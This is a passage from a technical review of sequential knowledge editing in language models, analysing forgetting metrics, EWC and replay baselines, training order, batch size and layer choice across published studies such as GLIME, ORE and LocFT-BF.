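Jang and colleagues describe FUAR as the number of facts forgotten to learn one new fact, but it compares percentage points, and the tests differ in size. In their full benchmark, one point is about 175 sentences on the test of unchanging facts and about nine on the test of changed facts. FUAR also uses net scores, so for the 1,000 questions in the table above it would be zero, despite the 60 lost facts, as long as the model had learned anything.

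A version based on counts would divide the number of right-to-wrong changes by the number of successful edits. With 60 such changes and 500 successful edits, the ratio would be 0.12. With ten times as many upstream questions and the same rate of loss, it would be 1.2. Either version can compare editors on the same tests, but neither gives an absolute measure of how much the model forgets per edit.

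### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Whether a fact counts as lost depends on how it is tested. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguished producing an answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") from judging a proposed one ("Is this the cure?"). They taught 150 invented facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the answers collapsed quickly, while their ability to judge proposed answers declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

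Guessing accounts for some of this gap, since a model that guesses scores 50% at judging and close to zero at producing. It cannot explain why the level was higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts before the switch. But the facts came from recent fine-tuning, and older knowledge may fade differently.

A multiple-choice test shows the right answer among its options, so it probably measures recognition more than recall. This would fit the Llama 2 results after MEMIT, where the PIQA score held up but the Natural Questions score fell almost to zero. Davidson and colleagues also found that the models' loss on the original training sentences rose as recall collapsed, but did not predict performance on verification. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so a rise in perplexity on sentences that state particular facts could indicate failing recall.

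The two abilities also differed when the experimenters replaced a fact with a new one. The models produced the new answer but accepted both the new answer and the old one. After Helen Marsh's move, such a model would name Calder Rail as her employer and still agree that she works for Norfield Bank.

### An unchanged MMLU score after 1,000 edits

An edited model may keep a fact and still misuse it. Many products give the model documents retrieved from a database along with the user's question, and when a document disagrees with the model's memory, the model has to choose between them. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests whether editing affects this choice for unedited facts.

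Anand made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and LoRA at a gentle and an aggressive setting. The test facts shared no subject with the edits. Of 500 candidate test facts, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompt wordings.

Each test pairs a question $q$ with a passage $c$. If the question is where Peter Oduya works, the passage might name Calder Rail instead of Norfield Bank. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

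$$M(q,c) = \log P(\text{alternative answer} \mid q,c) - \log P(\text{remembered answer} \mid q,c).$$

Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others gave the alternative as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim made to sound authoritative. A good model follows the update, resists the false claims, and has its widest margins where its choices are right. To measure how well the margins tracked correctness, Anand ranked the decisions by margin and calculated the error rate for the few most confident decisions, then for larger and larger shares. The area under the resulting curve (AURC) rises when the model's confident decisions become less reliable.

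Several controls tested whether any model with disturbed weights would do as badly. One repeated the evaluation with no edits and reproduced the original scores. Another added random noise to the same layers, matched in size to an editor's changes. A sweep of five noise levels then showed how much harm came with each degree of general damage. These are the results on Qwen:

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
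|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Strongest noise in the sweep | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but made the model much worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones. When Anand gave the models a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with gentle LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT.

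MEMIT is better evidence that editing does this harm without general damage than gentle LoRA, which Anand treats as the clearest evidence. MEMIT raised the model's perplexity by less than two points and still did more harm than the strongest noise. Gentle LoRA tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much did about four-fifths as much harm.

The unchanged MMLU score is also weaker evidence than its four decimal places suggest. Every MMLU value in the paper is a multiple of 0.0025, so the test probably had about 400 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. A score of 0.6275 would then be 251 correct answers, but not necessarily the same 251 before and after. One of the weaker noise levels raised the score to 0.6450.

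Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method collapsed to near 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. Perplexity would have ranked the damage wrongly, because Qwen edited with AlphaEdit had lower perplexity than Qwen edited with aggressive LoRA, which still scored 61% on MMLU.

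The collapses depended partly on the order of the edits and the batch size. Across three orders of the same edits, Qwen scored 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75% on MMLU after editing with AlphaEdit, and with batches of 200 edits it scored 57.5%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use a sample to estimate which existing knowledge to protect, and Anand reduced its size from 100,000 to 20,000 to save computation, but otherwise used the editors' published settings. Anand did not test whether the smaller sample contributed to the failures.

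The findings about retrieved documents have several limits. On Mistral, the harm from gentle LoRA varied more than threefold with the order of the edits, and the replication on zsRE used only 66 test facts. A control that trained each edit towards another fact's answer reproduced the narrowing of margins seen with aggressive LoRA after 100 edits, so Anand attributes the narrowing to the fine-tuning itself. The margins predicted which individual facts would fail with gentle LoRA but not with MEMIT. The retrieval test also gave the model conflicting documents for every question, which is harsher than ordinary use, so the drop of 12 to 14 points does not estimate the loss in a typical product.

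## Running continual-learning baselines and reading their results

Papers on sequential editing often use plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and fine-tuning with replay as continual-learning baselines. A bad result for EWC or replay can mean that the method does not suit editing, or just that the experimenters set it up to protect only the edits.

### What each baseline trains on

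**Plain continual fine-tuning** starts from the parameters that the previous edit left behind, $\theta_{t-1}$, and lowers the loss on the new edit alone:

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t).$$

The loss has no term for Peter Oduya, the capital of France or any earlier edit, so the method does not protect any of them. The only way to limit forgetting is to train less, by using a small learning rate, making few passes, or stopping once the answer is right.

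**EWC** adds its penalty in three steps:

1. Choose a sample of the data whose knowledge should survive.
2. Estimate the importance $F_i$ of each parameter $\theta_i$. This is the squared slope of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to that parameter, averaged over the sample.
3. Train on the edit with a penalty for moving important parameters.

SevenNet's *Forgetting-prevented (Continual-learning) fine-tuning (reEWC)*, a guide to retraining neural networks that simulate atoms, gives the penalty in its standard form. Added to the edit loss, it is

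$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters before any fine-tuning and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose one parameter has an importance of 4 and another 0.01. Moving each by 0.1 costs $0.02\lambda$ for the important one and $0.00005\lambda$ for the other, so the edit goes mostly into parameters that the sample hardly uses. EWC therefore protects whatever the sample contains. With importance estimated from general quiz questions, it protects upstream knowledge. With importance estimated from earlier edits, it protects those edits.

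**Replay** trains on each new edit together with a few stored examples, $R_t$, drawn from a buffer:

$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\,\frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R_t} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The buffer can hold earlier edits, upstream examples or both, and replay directly protects only the kinds of example in the buffer. Uniform sampling also protects early edits more than later ones. If the program draws one earlier edit for each new one, edit $j$ in a run of $T$ is drawn about $\ln(T/j)$ times. In a run of 1,000, the first edit, Helen Marsh's, is drawn about seven times, edit 500 about 0.7 times and edit 900 about 0.1 times, so most of the later edits are never replayed.

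### Penalties that follow the model

Lin and colleagues adapted EWC to a stream of corrections and changed the anchor. Their penalty in round $t$ measures each parameter's distance from its value after the previous round:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{t-1,i})^2,$$

where $\bar F_i$ is a running sum of importance estimates from earlier rounds. They also tested a simpler penalty, online L2, which uses the same anchor and treats every parameter as equally important.

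With this anchor, small permitted changes can add up. Suppose every edit pulls a parameter the same way with slope $g$. Minimising the edit loss plus the penalty moves the parameter $g/(\lambda F)$ from the anchor. If the anchor is the original value, the total shift stays at $g/(\lambda F)$ however many edits follow, but if it is the previous value, the shift grows to $Tg/(\lambda F)$ after $T$ edits. A shift of 0.001 per edit then becomes 1.0 after 1,000 edits. Real edits pull in different directions and partly cancel. If the directions were random, the typical total would be about 0.03, but the penalty still wouldn't pull the parameter back toward its original value.

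An anchor at the original weights preserves upstream knowledge but weakens earlier edits, because it pulls parameters back towards their values from before those edits. The moving anchor keeps parameters close to where the last edit left them, so it also preserves any damage that edits have already done.

Lin and colleagues' results fit this account. With online EWC, accuracy on upstream questions averaged 73.4% over the run but ended at 68.6%. With online L2, it averaged 73.5% and ended at 71.1%. They did not test a penalty tied to the original weights, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the anchor.

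### A thousand edits to a 60-million-parameter T5

Hartvigsen and colleagues made the best-known case against these baselines, testing them on models far smaller than those researchers edit now. They trained a single layer of T5, one edit at a time, and froze the rest. Their own editor, GRACE, stored the 200 facts, each in five wordings, in 137 entries. GRACE needs at least one entry per distinct answer, so the edits had at most 137 different answers.

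Their replay baseline started again from the original model at each periodic retraining, so its upstream loss does not accumulate over a thousand successive changes to the model. The last column is the upstream loss divided by the gain on the edits, both measured relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Upstream F1 | F1 on the edits | Upstream loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited T5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | – |
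| Plain fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Retraining on all past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Retraining scored 0.17 higher than plain fine-tuning on the edits but 0.29 lower upstream, a loss of 1.7 points for each additional point gained. Training one layer on 1,000 short questions with at most 137 answers was enough to cause this loss, even from a fresh start, with no upstream examples in the training data to counteract it.

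EWC did not improve results on the edits and scored slightly lower on upstream data than plain fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report the penalty strength or the data used to estimate parameter importance. It states that its editors have access only to the edits, not the original training data. If the EWC baseline followed that rule, its penalty could protect only parameters that mattered for earlier edits, so its upstream score does not show how well EWC would work with upstream data.

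The same baselines did worse on GPT-2 XL, where 1,392 edits replaced false sentences in biographies. Before editing, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the accurate sentences from those biographies, mixed with 200 sentences of web text. The table gives perplexities after all the edits (lower is better).

| Method | Web text | Corrected sentences | Already accurate sentences | Seconds per edit |
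|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1,449.3 | 28.14 | 107.76 | 0.26 |
| EWC | 1,485.7 | 29.24 | 109.59 | 0.29 |
| Retraining on all past edits | 2,394.3 | 35.34 | 195.82 | 23.4 |

All three methods learned the corrections but badly degraded the model on ordinary text. The metric averages perplexity over separate sentences, so a few sentences with very high perplexity may account for much of the web-text figures, but perplexity also rose on the accurate biography sentences. Retraining did worst even on the corrected sentences, although it replayed them. These edits were whole sentences, nearly all different, and were harder to fit than a one-word answer in five wordings.

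### Where retraining on edits helped both scores

On Supreme Court rulings, retraining on past edits beat plain fine-tuning on both measures. The unedited classifier had an upstream accuracy of 0.99. Plain fine-tuning finished at 0.52 upstream and 0.52 on the edits, EWC at 0.67 and 0.50, and retraining at 0.67 and 0.83. Retraining still lost about a third of the upstream accuracy, but replaying only edits evidently does not always lower it more than plain fine-tuning does.

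A likely reason is that the edits resembled the upstream data. Both were court opinions that the classifier had to sort by topic, so replaying a buffer of corrected rulings from 1991 to 2009 also trained it to sort rulings from the 1980s. Replaying zsRE questions about obscure people and buildings, by contrast, gives T5 very little training in what it needs for Natural Questions.

Part of the remaining loss may come from conflicting labels rather than forgetting. To make the task harder, Hartvigsen and colleagues merged three topics into broader ones in the training data, for example by relabelling "Unions" as "Economic Activity". The rulings used for edits kept the original topics. The upstream rulings almost certainly carried the merged labels, since the unedited classifier scored 0.99 on them. A classifier that learned "Unions" from an edit and consistently applied it to a strike case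 from 1985 would then lose upstream accuracy.

### Replay from two memories

Lin and colleagues published a more favourable result in 2022, from 100 rounds of reading-comprehension questions. Plain fine-tuning had to correct about 3,000 errors, or roughly 30 a round.

Lin and colleagues' replay methods drew on one memory containing the whole upstream dataset, SQuAD, and another containing the errors corrected so far. They reasoned that a single memory would be unsuitable because the upstream data far outnumbered the errors. They report that separate memories worked better in practice, but give no figures. When they replayed examples, they added 32 from memory to the round's errors, so about half of that round's training examples were old.

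They compared three ways of choosing the 32. Experience replay picks at random. The other two methods first fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the current errors and test it on a pool of candidates from memory. Maximally interfered replay (MIR) then takes the candidates whose loss has risen most, meaning those that the coming update is about to damage. MaxLoss, the paper's own variant, takes the candidates with the highest loss on the temporary copy, whether or not the update caused it. These are some of the scores at the end of the run, with replay in every round:

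| Method | Upstream questions | All past questions | New questions of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 80.27% | 36.13% | 31.25% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.21% | 77.73% | 48.91% |
| Online L2 | 71.09% | 83.59% | 51.17% |
| Online EWC | 68.55% | 85.74% | 53.28% |
| Experience replay | 78.13% | 86.52% | 52.73% |
| MIR, 256 candidates | 79.49% | 90.43% | 51.25% |
| MaxLoss, 1,024 candidates | 80.66% | 91.02% | 50.78% |

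With the best version of MaxLoss, the model kept its upstream accuracy and did better on past questions, but its upstream accuracy was only slightly higher than the untouched model's. Every upstream and past-question score in this table is a multiple of 1/512, rounded to two decimals, so each probably comes from a single sample of 512 questions, although the paper's appendix describes averages over 40 runs. If so, MaxLoss got 413 upstream questions right (80.66%) and the untouched model 411. The MaxLoss score is also the best of three pool sizes, and the other two ended at 77.54%. The gap between MaxLoss and plain fine-tuning, 74 questions out of 512, is far too large to be explained by sampling noise or by choosing the best pool size.

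Some of the upstream test questions may have been among the replayed examples, but the effect on the score would be small. The run replayed at most 3,200 examples, and SQuAD has about 87,000 training questions, so the expected overlap is at most 19 of the 512 test questions. Even if the model answered all 19 correctly only because of replay, they would account for less than four of the 14 points. Replaying SQuAD questions may also have taught the model more about SQuAD, in which case the score partly measures new upstream learning.

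The penalties helped more with past questions than with upstream ones. Online EWC beat plain fine-tuning by 8.0 points on past questions and 2.3 on upstream ones. Its importance estimates start with the first round of the stream, so they never directly include the original training data. Online L2, which has no importance estimates, gained 5.9 points on past questions and 4.9 on upstream ones. These results would fit the explanation that EWC protects the data behind its estimates, but the two methods' upstream scores differ by only 13 questions. EWC was also less reliable than replay. When Lin and colleagues made each round's questions more varied without retuning the methods, EWC's overall score fell below that of plain fine-tuning, while replay stayed ahead.

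They also combined MIR with the L2 penalty, which raised the overall score from 69.3% to 69.9%. Upstream accuracy stayed at 79.49%, and accuracy on past questions fell from 90.43% to 90.04%. The improvement came from questions the model had not yet seen, so it is weak evidence that adding a penalty to replay further reduces forgetting. *SuRe* (2025), on prioritised replay for large language models, also treats replay and weight consolidation as complementary.

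### How the later paper summarised the earlier one

Hartvigsen and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that EWC, experience replay and MIR help the model remember some previous inputs but quickly erode performance on earlier tasks. The table supports the claim of erosion only for EWC. Upstream accuracy fell from the untouched model's by almost 12 points with EWC, but by 2.1 with random replay and 0.8 with MIR, while accuracy on past questions more than doubled with both replay methods. When Lin and colleagues replayed only every third round, random replay ended at 72.5% upstream accuracy, which is closer to Hartvigsen and colleagues' description but still six points better than plain fine-tuning.

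The later paper also cites the experiment to support the claim that continual-learning methods overfit in sequential editing. In the original paper, the remark about overfitting concerns plain fine-tuning, and the authors introduce the penalties to prevent overfitting.

### Testing the buffer explanation

The two studies suggest that a model keeps what its replay buffer contains. T5 kept the edits but lost upstream knowledge when Hartvigsen and colleagues replayed edits, while BART kept both when Lin and colleagues replayed both edits and upstream data.

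The closest match between the studies strengthens the case. As a reference point, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the original BART model once on all the errors it had made in the stream, together with a subset of the upstream data. The retraining baseline also starts from the original model and trains on every past correction, but it doesn't include upstream examples. The fine-tuned BART model scored 83.8% upstream and 93.8% on past questions, compared with 80.3% and 36.1% for the original.

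But the studies differ in much besides the buffer:

| | T5 on zsRE | BART-base on the question stream |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall a fact from memory | Find the answer in a passage |
| Parameters trained | One layer | No frozen layers described |
| Errors per ordinary update | 1 | About 30 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| Replay starts from | The original model | The current model |
| Examples replayed | All past edits | 32 at a time |
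| Upstream test | Natural Questions | Sample of SQuAD |

The learning rates differ by a factor of more than 300, and the number of examples per update also affects the results. The tuning also differed. Lin and colleagues chose settings on 32 separate validation streams, using a score that included upstream retention. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried six learning rates and report which worked best, but not by what measure. If they judged by edit success, their tuning favoured settings that sacrificed upstream knowledge. BART's upstream task was also easier to preserve, because every example exercises the same skill, finding an answer in a passage, and about a tenth of the stream's questions came from the upstream source.

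Comparisons within each study avoid most of these problems, but not all of them fit the rule. Replaying edits raised upstream accuracy on court rulings from 0.52 to 0.67, although the buffer contained no upstream examples. On GPT-2 XL, replay made the replayed sentences less probable than plain fine-tuning did. All four results fit a weaker version of the rule, that replay tends to preserve whatever its examples resemble, provided that training fits those examples. Neither study tested this properly, which would require running one editor on one model with four buffers: empty, edits only, upstream examples only, and both.

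### What the editors of 2026 replay

Newer editors still use replay as one component. Two from 2026 store only past edits in the replay buffer, and each adds a separate loss term for everything else the model should retain.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduce GLIME, which trains on each new edit together with three earlier ones. It also trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a general request $u$, a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with the loss

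$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid u) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid u)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The requests have nothing to do with the edits. Several other language models wrote the responses, so the pairs are not a sample of the edited model's own training data, but they rehearse ordinary answering. A final component removes from each update the directions that earlier edits used.

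The researchers switched each component on and off, which comes close to the missing experiment. They edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with counterfactual facts and let it generate its answers freely once all the edits were in place. With the restriction on directions switched off, the results were:

| Preference pairs | Replay of past edits | Edits retained | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
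|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| No | Yes | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Yes | No | 59.7% | 39.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.0% | 38.5% |

Replaying edits quadrupled edit retention but did not help with the unrelated questions. The buffer explanation predicts this pattern, and this time the model, task and tuning were held constant. The effect of the preference pairs is harder to explain this way, because they contain none of the edits yet raised edit retention almost as much as replay did. Without them, the model may have been so damaged that it could hardly answer any questions, including those about the edits.

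Other results in the ablation also show signs of that damage. With replay and the restriction on directions but no preference pairs, the model still gave the new answer to 82.6% of the edited prompts, but it chose the right option on only 1.4% of four-option questions about the same facts. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

Jung and colleagues call the unrelated questions a test of locality, but they score the answers against reference answers, and the unedited model gets only 57.1% with teacher forcing. With free generation, the complete GLIME scored 37.9%. GRACE, which does not change the original weights, scored 71.4% on the same questions, so even the complete GLIME had probably lost a good deal of accuracy. On five general benchmarks, GLIME scored almost the same as AlphaEdit, which uses neither replay nor preference pairs.

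A replay weight of 0.1 gave better overall results than 0.05 or 0.2, so more replay did not simply trade other knowledge for edits. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 left edit retention about the same (83.0% and 82.4%) but lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 37.9% to 29.8%. Halving it to 0.05 lowered edit retention to 74.3% and accuracy on unrelated questions to 9.6%. Replay did not help every editor. Adding it to AlphaEdit reduced edit retention from 60.4% to 53.0% and accuracy on unrelated questions from 20.9% to 16.6%. AlphaEdit constrains its changes to the model's weights to protect existing knowledge, and rehearsing old edits may interfere with that.

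Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduce the other editor, ORE, in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*. It leaves the weights frozen and learns small adjustments to the model's internal activations. They designed it for batches of edits and added replay only for sequential editing, drawing one earlier edit at a time. To preserve knowledge outside the edits, ORE penalises any difference between the edited and original models' output probabilities on unrelated prompts. This amounts to rehearsing the original model's own answers, right or wrong, and needs no access to the original training data. The penalty has twice the weight of the edit loss.

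In sequential tests on Llama 3 8B, ORE's success rate on zsRE was 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for AlphaEdit, but its accuracy on unrelated questions was lower (29.2% against 32.6%). On CounterFact, ORE succeeded on fewer edits (86.8% against 98.9%) but preserved more of the neighbouring facts (85.3% against 67.9%). ReFT, the simpler method on which ORE builds, succeeded on 19.5% of the zsRE edits and 42.0% of the CounterFact edits. Yu and colleagues did not run the sequential tests without replay, so it is unclear how much of ORE's lead over ReFT comes from the single replayed edit.

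## How training order, batch size and location cause the damage

Plain fine-tuning computes its loss only on the current edit, so nothing in the loss prevents changes to shared parameters that other facts depend on. Even a two-parameter model can show how these changes damage both earlier edits and upstream knowledge.

### Two parameters and three facts

Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and computes a score for each of three questions.

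| Question | Score | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh's employer (edit 1) | $a$ | 1 |
| The hospital's director (edit 2) | $0.6a + 0.8b$ | −1 |
| The capital of France (never edited) | $b$ | 0, as before |

The loss for an edit is half the squared gap between its score and the score it needs. Training on edit 1 moves $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0. The loss for edit 2 is then

$$L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6a + 0.8b + 1)^2,$$

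which has no term that holds $a$ at 1. Its slope moves both parameters, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, until the score reaches −1 at $a = 0.04$ and $b = -1.28$. Edit 2 has succeeded, but Helen Marsh's score has dropped from 1 to 0.04.

The harm grows faster than the distance the weights move. The loss on edit 1 is 0.12 halfway through training on edit 2 and 0.46 by the end. Training each edit until its loss is almost zero therefore harms other facts much more than stopping early does.

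If the program goes over both edits repeatedly, correcting each in turn, it gradually recovers the earlier one. Helen Marsh's score rises from 0.04 after the first pass to 0.65, 0.88 and 0.96 after the next three. The parameters approach $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, the only values that satisfy both edits. But the extra passes do more damage to a fact that nobody edited. The score for the capital of France, which should have stayed at 0, moves from −1.28 after the first pass towards −2.

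The damage to edit 1 also depends on how much the two edits overlap. If the score for edit 2 were $0.1a + 0.995b$, training on it once would leave Helen Marsh's score at 0.89. In a large network, a small training step of size $\eta$ on edit $t$ changes the loss on another fact $j$ by about

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, g_t \cdot g_j,$$

where $g_t$ and $g_j$ are the slopes of the two losses with respect to the parameters. The step harms fact $j$ if the slopes point in opposing directions and has almost no effect if they are perpendicular.

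### Interference in real networks

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, tested two trained editors, RLEdit and MALMEN, with several gradient steps per batch of edits instead of the usual one. Edit success and generalisation rose at first, but specificity fell with every added step, and beyond a certain number of steps performance dropped sharply. In sequential runs with 30 edits per batch, two steps worked best. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, likewise attribute the decline of locate-then-edit methods to over-optimised edits and growing weight norms.

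Successive edits can interfere even when they change weights in the same direction. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) compared the weights that each edit changed most in models that process both images and text. Early edits changed varied sets of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. Earlier edits then failed because the changes accumulated. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, two editors that repeatedly fine-tuned the last language layer fell to near-zero accuracy by 250 edits, which the paper also attributes to compounding.

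Overlap is only one possible cause of forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sets out three accounts that predict different patterns of loss:

- If training mainly teaches the model to answer everything, whether or not it knows, any set of unknown facts should do similar damage.
- If the model is running out of storage, losses should be spread widely and grow with the number of facts.
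- If facts interfere because their internal representations overlap, the losses should concentrate on similar entities.

The paper varied overlap and scale separately in synthetic data and concluded that semantic overlap causes the interference. If so, changing Helen Marsh's employer in the model is more likely to damage facts about similar people than arithmetic.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into models one after another and found that after twenty writes, the original fact was still detectable in the log-probabilities, even where the model answered wrongly. Overwriting an edit can therefore mean making another answer more probable without erasing the first.

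### One edit at a time, or all of them repeatedly

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues examined the code behind earlier fine-tuning baselines and found that it usually trained each edit to convergence before moving to the next. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it passes over the whole dataset several times and changes the model a little for each example.

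They compared the two orders on four fine-tuning editors, keeping the batch size at one and the other settings constant. The table shows results for two of these editors on 1,000 zsRE edits. FT-M trains the feed-forward part of one layer, and AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that assigns more of its added parameters to the weight matrices that matter most. "Edits kept" is the share of edits that the model answers correctly when generating freely at the end of the run. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks: MMLU, Natural Questions, school mathematics, translation and judging whether film reviews are positive. Each cell gives the depth-first result, then the breadth-first one.

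| Model | Editor | Edits kept | Rewordings | Capability | Unedited capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
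| Qwen2.5 7B | AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |

To see when the depth-first edits failed, the experimenters split the 1,000 edits for Llama 3 into fifths and retested every earlier fifth after training on each new one. The early fifths scored high at first, then declined as training continued. With breadth-first training, all five rose together to nearly 100%. The low depth-first score therefore came mostly from forgetting, and changing the training order was enough to prevent it.

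Changing the order did not restore upstream knowledge. Llama 3 kept 99.7% of its edits but scored 39.3 on capability, 18 points below the unedited model. Mistral scored 15.6, near the average of 15 expected from random guessing, which would get about 50% on the film reviews, 25% on MMLU and close to zero on the other three tests. Mistral still correctly answered every edited question and 83.5% of the rewordings.

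Breadth-first training improved edit retention in almost every case, but capability fell in nine of the 24 combinations of editor, model and dataset. Yang and colleagues' statement that it improves performance across all methods therefore does not hold for capability. Capability fell most with AdaLoRA on Llama 3 and CounterFact, from 49.9 to 39.3, while the share of edits kept rose from 8.4% to 96.3%. The two-parameter model shows the same trade-off, because satisfying every edit at once can require moving the parameters further from their original values.

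A better training order also can't fix an editor's other faults. FT-L, which trains only on the last token of the new answer, kept less than 1% of the edits in either order. RoseLoRA, which changes very few parameters, preserved capability almost perfectly but never kept more than 4.1% of the edits.

### Larger batches

With a batch size of one, the program changes the weights after every single edit. With a batch of $B$ edits, it averages their slopes first and makes one change:

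$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i.$$

Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ edits divides any component that comes from only one edit by $B$, but leaves components shared by all the edits at full strength. Yang and colleagues argue that the gradient from a single edit varies so much that updating the model with it makes the model unstable.

In the zsRE tests, larger batches raised FT-M's capability substantially, until it overtook AdaLoRA's. AdaLoRA gained less, probably because its small added matrices already limit how much the model can change. Larger batches also reduced generalisation, slightly for FT-M and more noticeably for AdaLoRA.

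The experiment shows that batch size matters, but not why. One pass over 1,000 edits changes the weights 1,000 times with a batch size of one and 20 times with a batch size of 50. Larger batches may have helped because the slopes were less noisy, because the weights moved less in total, or both. In the two-parameter model, averaging alone would not have preserved the answer about the capital of France, because training on both edits together also ends at $a = 1$ and $b = -2$. A large network, however, has many weight settings that satisfy the same edits, and the path of training affects which one it reaches.

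### Which part of the network to train

Earlier editing methods based on fine-tuning usually trained the layers that locate-then-edit methods had selected. To test whether these were good choices, Yang and colleagues trained each layer of the three models separately. For each layer, they trained either the entire layer, its attention module (which passes information between tokens), its feed-forward module, or one of two matrices in the feed-forward module, the up-projection or the down-projection. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so these five options took 160 runs of 1,000 zsRE edits each.

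Almost every location could store the edits, so a high score on the edits is weak evidence that a method has found where a fact "is". Scores on rewordings, however, were highest after training larger modules and early layers, roughly the third to the eighth. Training a single projection matrix, especially in later layers, best preserved capability.

The experimenters prioritised capability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalisation later. They recommend a projection matrix in a later layer, but of their three choices, only the one for Llama 3, the down-projection in layer 22, follows this advice exactly. They chose the whole of layer 23 for Mistral and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen, although Qwen's later layers also gave strong results. A developer with a different model would still need to test several locations.

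The editor LocFT-BF combines breadth-first order, larger batches and a selected location. A comparison with training all parameters, run in the same fine-tuning toolkit on 3,000 zsRE edits, shows the effect of restricting the location.

| Model | Parameters trained | Edits kept | Rewordings | Capability | Unedited capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | All | 98.5% | 87.6% | 40.4 | 57.3 |
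| Llama 3 8B | One location | 95.1% | 79.1% | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | All | 96.4% | 87.4% | 16.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | One location | 95.0% | 71.4% | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | 99.2% | 84.7% | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | One location | 98.8% | 75.7% | 60.8 | 58.5 |

The effect of training location evidently depends on the model. On Llama 3 and Mistral, training one location recovered most of the lost capability but lowered scores on rewordings by 8 to 16 points. Yang and colleagues call the damage from full training catastrophic, which is fair for those two models, but under full training Qwen lost no capability on zsRE and only five points on CounterFact.

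### LocFT-BF at 3,000 and 100,000 edits

The main comparison used the experimenters' own implementation of LocFT-BF, whose scores differ somewhat from the toolkit's. It also included WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata facts, after the experimenters removed every question that any of the three models could already answer. Each run had 3,000 edits. The last column gives the best edits-kept score among six rival editors, including AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit.

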